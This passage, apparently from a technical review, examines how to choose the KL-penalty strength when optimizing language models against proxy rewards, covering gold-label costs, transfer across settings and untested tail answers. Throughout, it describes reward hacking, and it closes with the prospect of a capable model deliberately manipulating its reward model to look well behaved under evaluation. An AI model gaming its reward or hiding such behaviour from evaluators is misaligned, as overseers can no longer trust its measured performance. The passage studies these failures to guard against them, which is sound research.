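A rule-based reward is not necessarily safe to optimize. The text-accuracy score in the image experiments is rule-based, but it measures only the text, and unpenalized training on it produced legible words in noisy images with blurred backgrounds. In another experiment, the generator was trained to draw one to nine objects and tested on ten. It drew the right number 1% of the time before training, 9% after training with a fixed penalty weight of 0.04, 27% with a weight of 0.01 and 28% with no penalty. Here the score and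 the test measured the same thing, and weakening the penalty did not lower accuracy.

### What the gold labels cost

In the three-answer example, a designer could compare settings by drawing answers at each β and asking a person whether each is good. The probability of a good answer is 0.08 higher at the peak, β = 0.57, than in the base model, and detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 275 labels per setting. Distinguishing β = 0.57 from β = 0.4 takes about 14,000 labels per setting, which isn't worth the effort because choosing 0.4 would lower the probability by only 0.01.

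Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. An error of 0.43 lowers expected true value by 0.10 if β is too high and by 0.05 if it is too low. At β = 2 nearly all the expected true value is lost, while at β = 0 the designer still has the base model. A designer with few labels should therefore lean towards the lower of two settings that look equally good.

A designer may hesitate to hold back gold labels that could instead be used to train a better reward model. The formula of Aouad and colleagues suggests that holding back a few barely reduces the gain. If the gain grows with the square root of log(pM), keeping 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons for choosing β lowers it by less than 0.1% at p = 0.01. Holding out data is a much greater loss in the method of Lee and colleagues.

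The experiments above used far more gold labels than people could provide. Scoring 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts takes about ten million gold scores, which were available only because the gold reward was a network. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration using a stronger language model as the judge, or a reward model that needs too much compute to run all the time. This can work if the judge is much better than the proxy, but β is then only as reliable as the judge's scores. Gao and colleagues point out that human labelers may also reward an answer that only appears to be what they wanted.

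### Whether a setting carries over

Percentile ranks or a KL target stop β from depending on the reward's scale, but a setting can still fail to transfer. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. This is encouraging, but the experiments covered only two policy sizes. The best KL target did not carry over between optimization methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. It also rose with the size of the proxy.

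Changing how the reward is processed can also move the threshold. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) adds a reward to each word choice as a model writes. At a strength of 0.5, there was no sign of reward hacking. At higher strengths, the average reward kept rising, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the alternative fell below 40%. A tight upper limit on the reward for each step prevented this drop. A β tuned without such a limit may therefore be needlessly low once a designer adds one.

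The right strength can also differ between prompts. In the normal model of the earlier section, it is kβ₀ for a proxy of reliability k. Suppose k is 0.8 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the other half. The best single setting is 0.5β₀. In units of β₀s², its gain, net of the KL penalty, is 0.275 on the reliable prompts and −0.025 on the unreliable ones. The average gain is positive, so tuning on a mixed set of prompts would favor this setting. If users then send mostly prompts of the second kind, the optimized model does worse than the base model on this measure. Separate settings of 0.8β₀ and 0.2β₀ would gain 0.32 and 0.02, but they require enough gold labels to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

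Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also allow more than one exponent. They adjust the temperature of the reference model and give each of several reward models its own weight, then calibrate these weights to reduce reward hacking. They report better robustness without a loss of alignment performance. A designer has to estimate each additional weight from the same gold labels.

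### Answers that the gold labels never covered

The designer can estimate the result at any β from one labelled sample of the base model's answers, by reweighting each answer by e^(βr). The estimate fails when optimization favours answers that the sample doesn't contain. In the three-answer example, 100 draws from the base model have a 37% chance of missing the third answer. The designer then sees only the first two, for which a higher β is always better. At β = 2, the reweighted estimate of true value would be about 0.75, but the actual value would be 0.01.

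With 300 draws, the chance of missing the third answer falls to 5%. For an answer with a probability of one in a million, it takes about three million draws to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

Best-of-n has the same requirement. At n = 1,000, half of all winning answers come from the top 0.07% of the base model's scores, and a labelled sample of 1,000 contains on average less than one answer from that range. *Whether or Where?* (2026) designs an audit for this problem. It argues that preference accuracy, calibration and average margin, which people use to grade reward models, can miss the small upper tail that best-of-n searches. The audit measures true reward as a function of proxy rank, especially at the top ranks. According to the paper, the tail determines whether reward hacking is possible, and the correlation between proxy and true reward determines where it begins.

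This suggests labelling answers drawn from the optimized distribution instead of the base. At β = 1 the third answer makes up half of the system's answers, so a labelled sample of ten would miss it only about once in a thousand tries. The designer can raise β in steps and label fresh answers at each one, keeping the steps small because bad answers can become common as abruptly as in the one-in-a-million example.

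A designer without such labels can instead use a worst-case guarantee. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of best-of-n that eliminates reward hacking in theory, but says it may be too conservative in practice.

Developers can also use fresh labels to retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate from their reinforcement-learning formula that splitting the optimization into k equal rounds, with new preference data collected between them, raises the final gold reward by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. The new data cover the answers that the current model gives, which is where the old proxy had gone wrong. Retraining does not reduce the ordinary noise that a reflects.

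They did not run that experiment, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds are short enough. They also warn against extrapolating their curves to more capable systems, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. A system that could do so might look well behaved at every optimization strength tested with gold labels.
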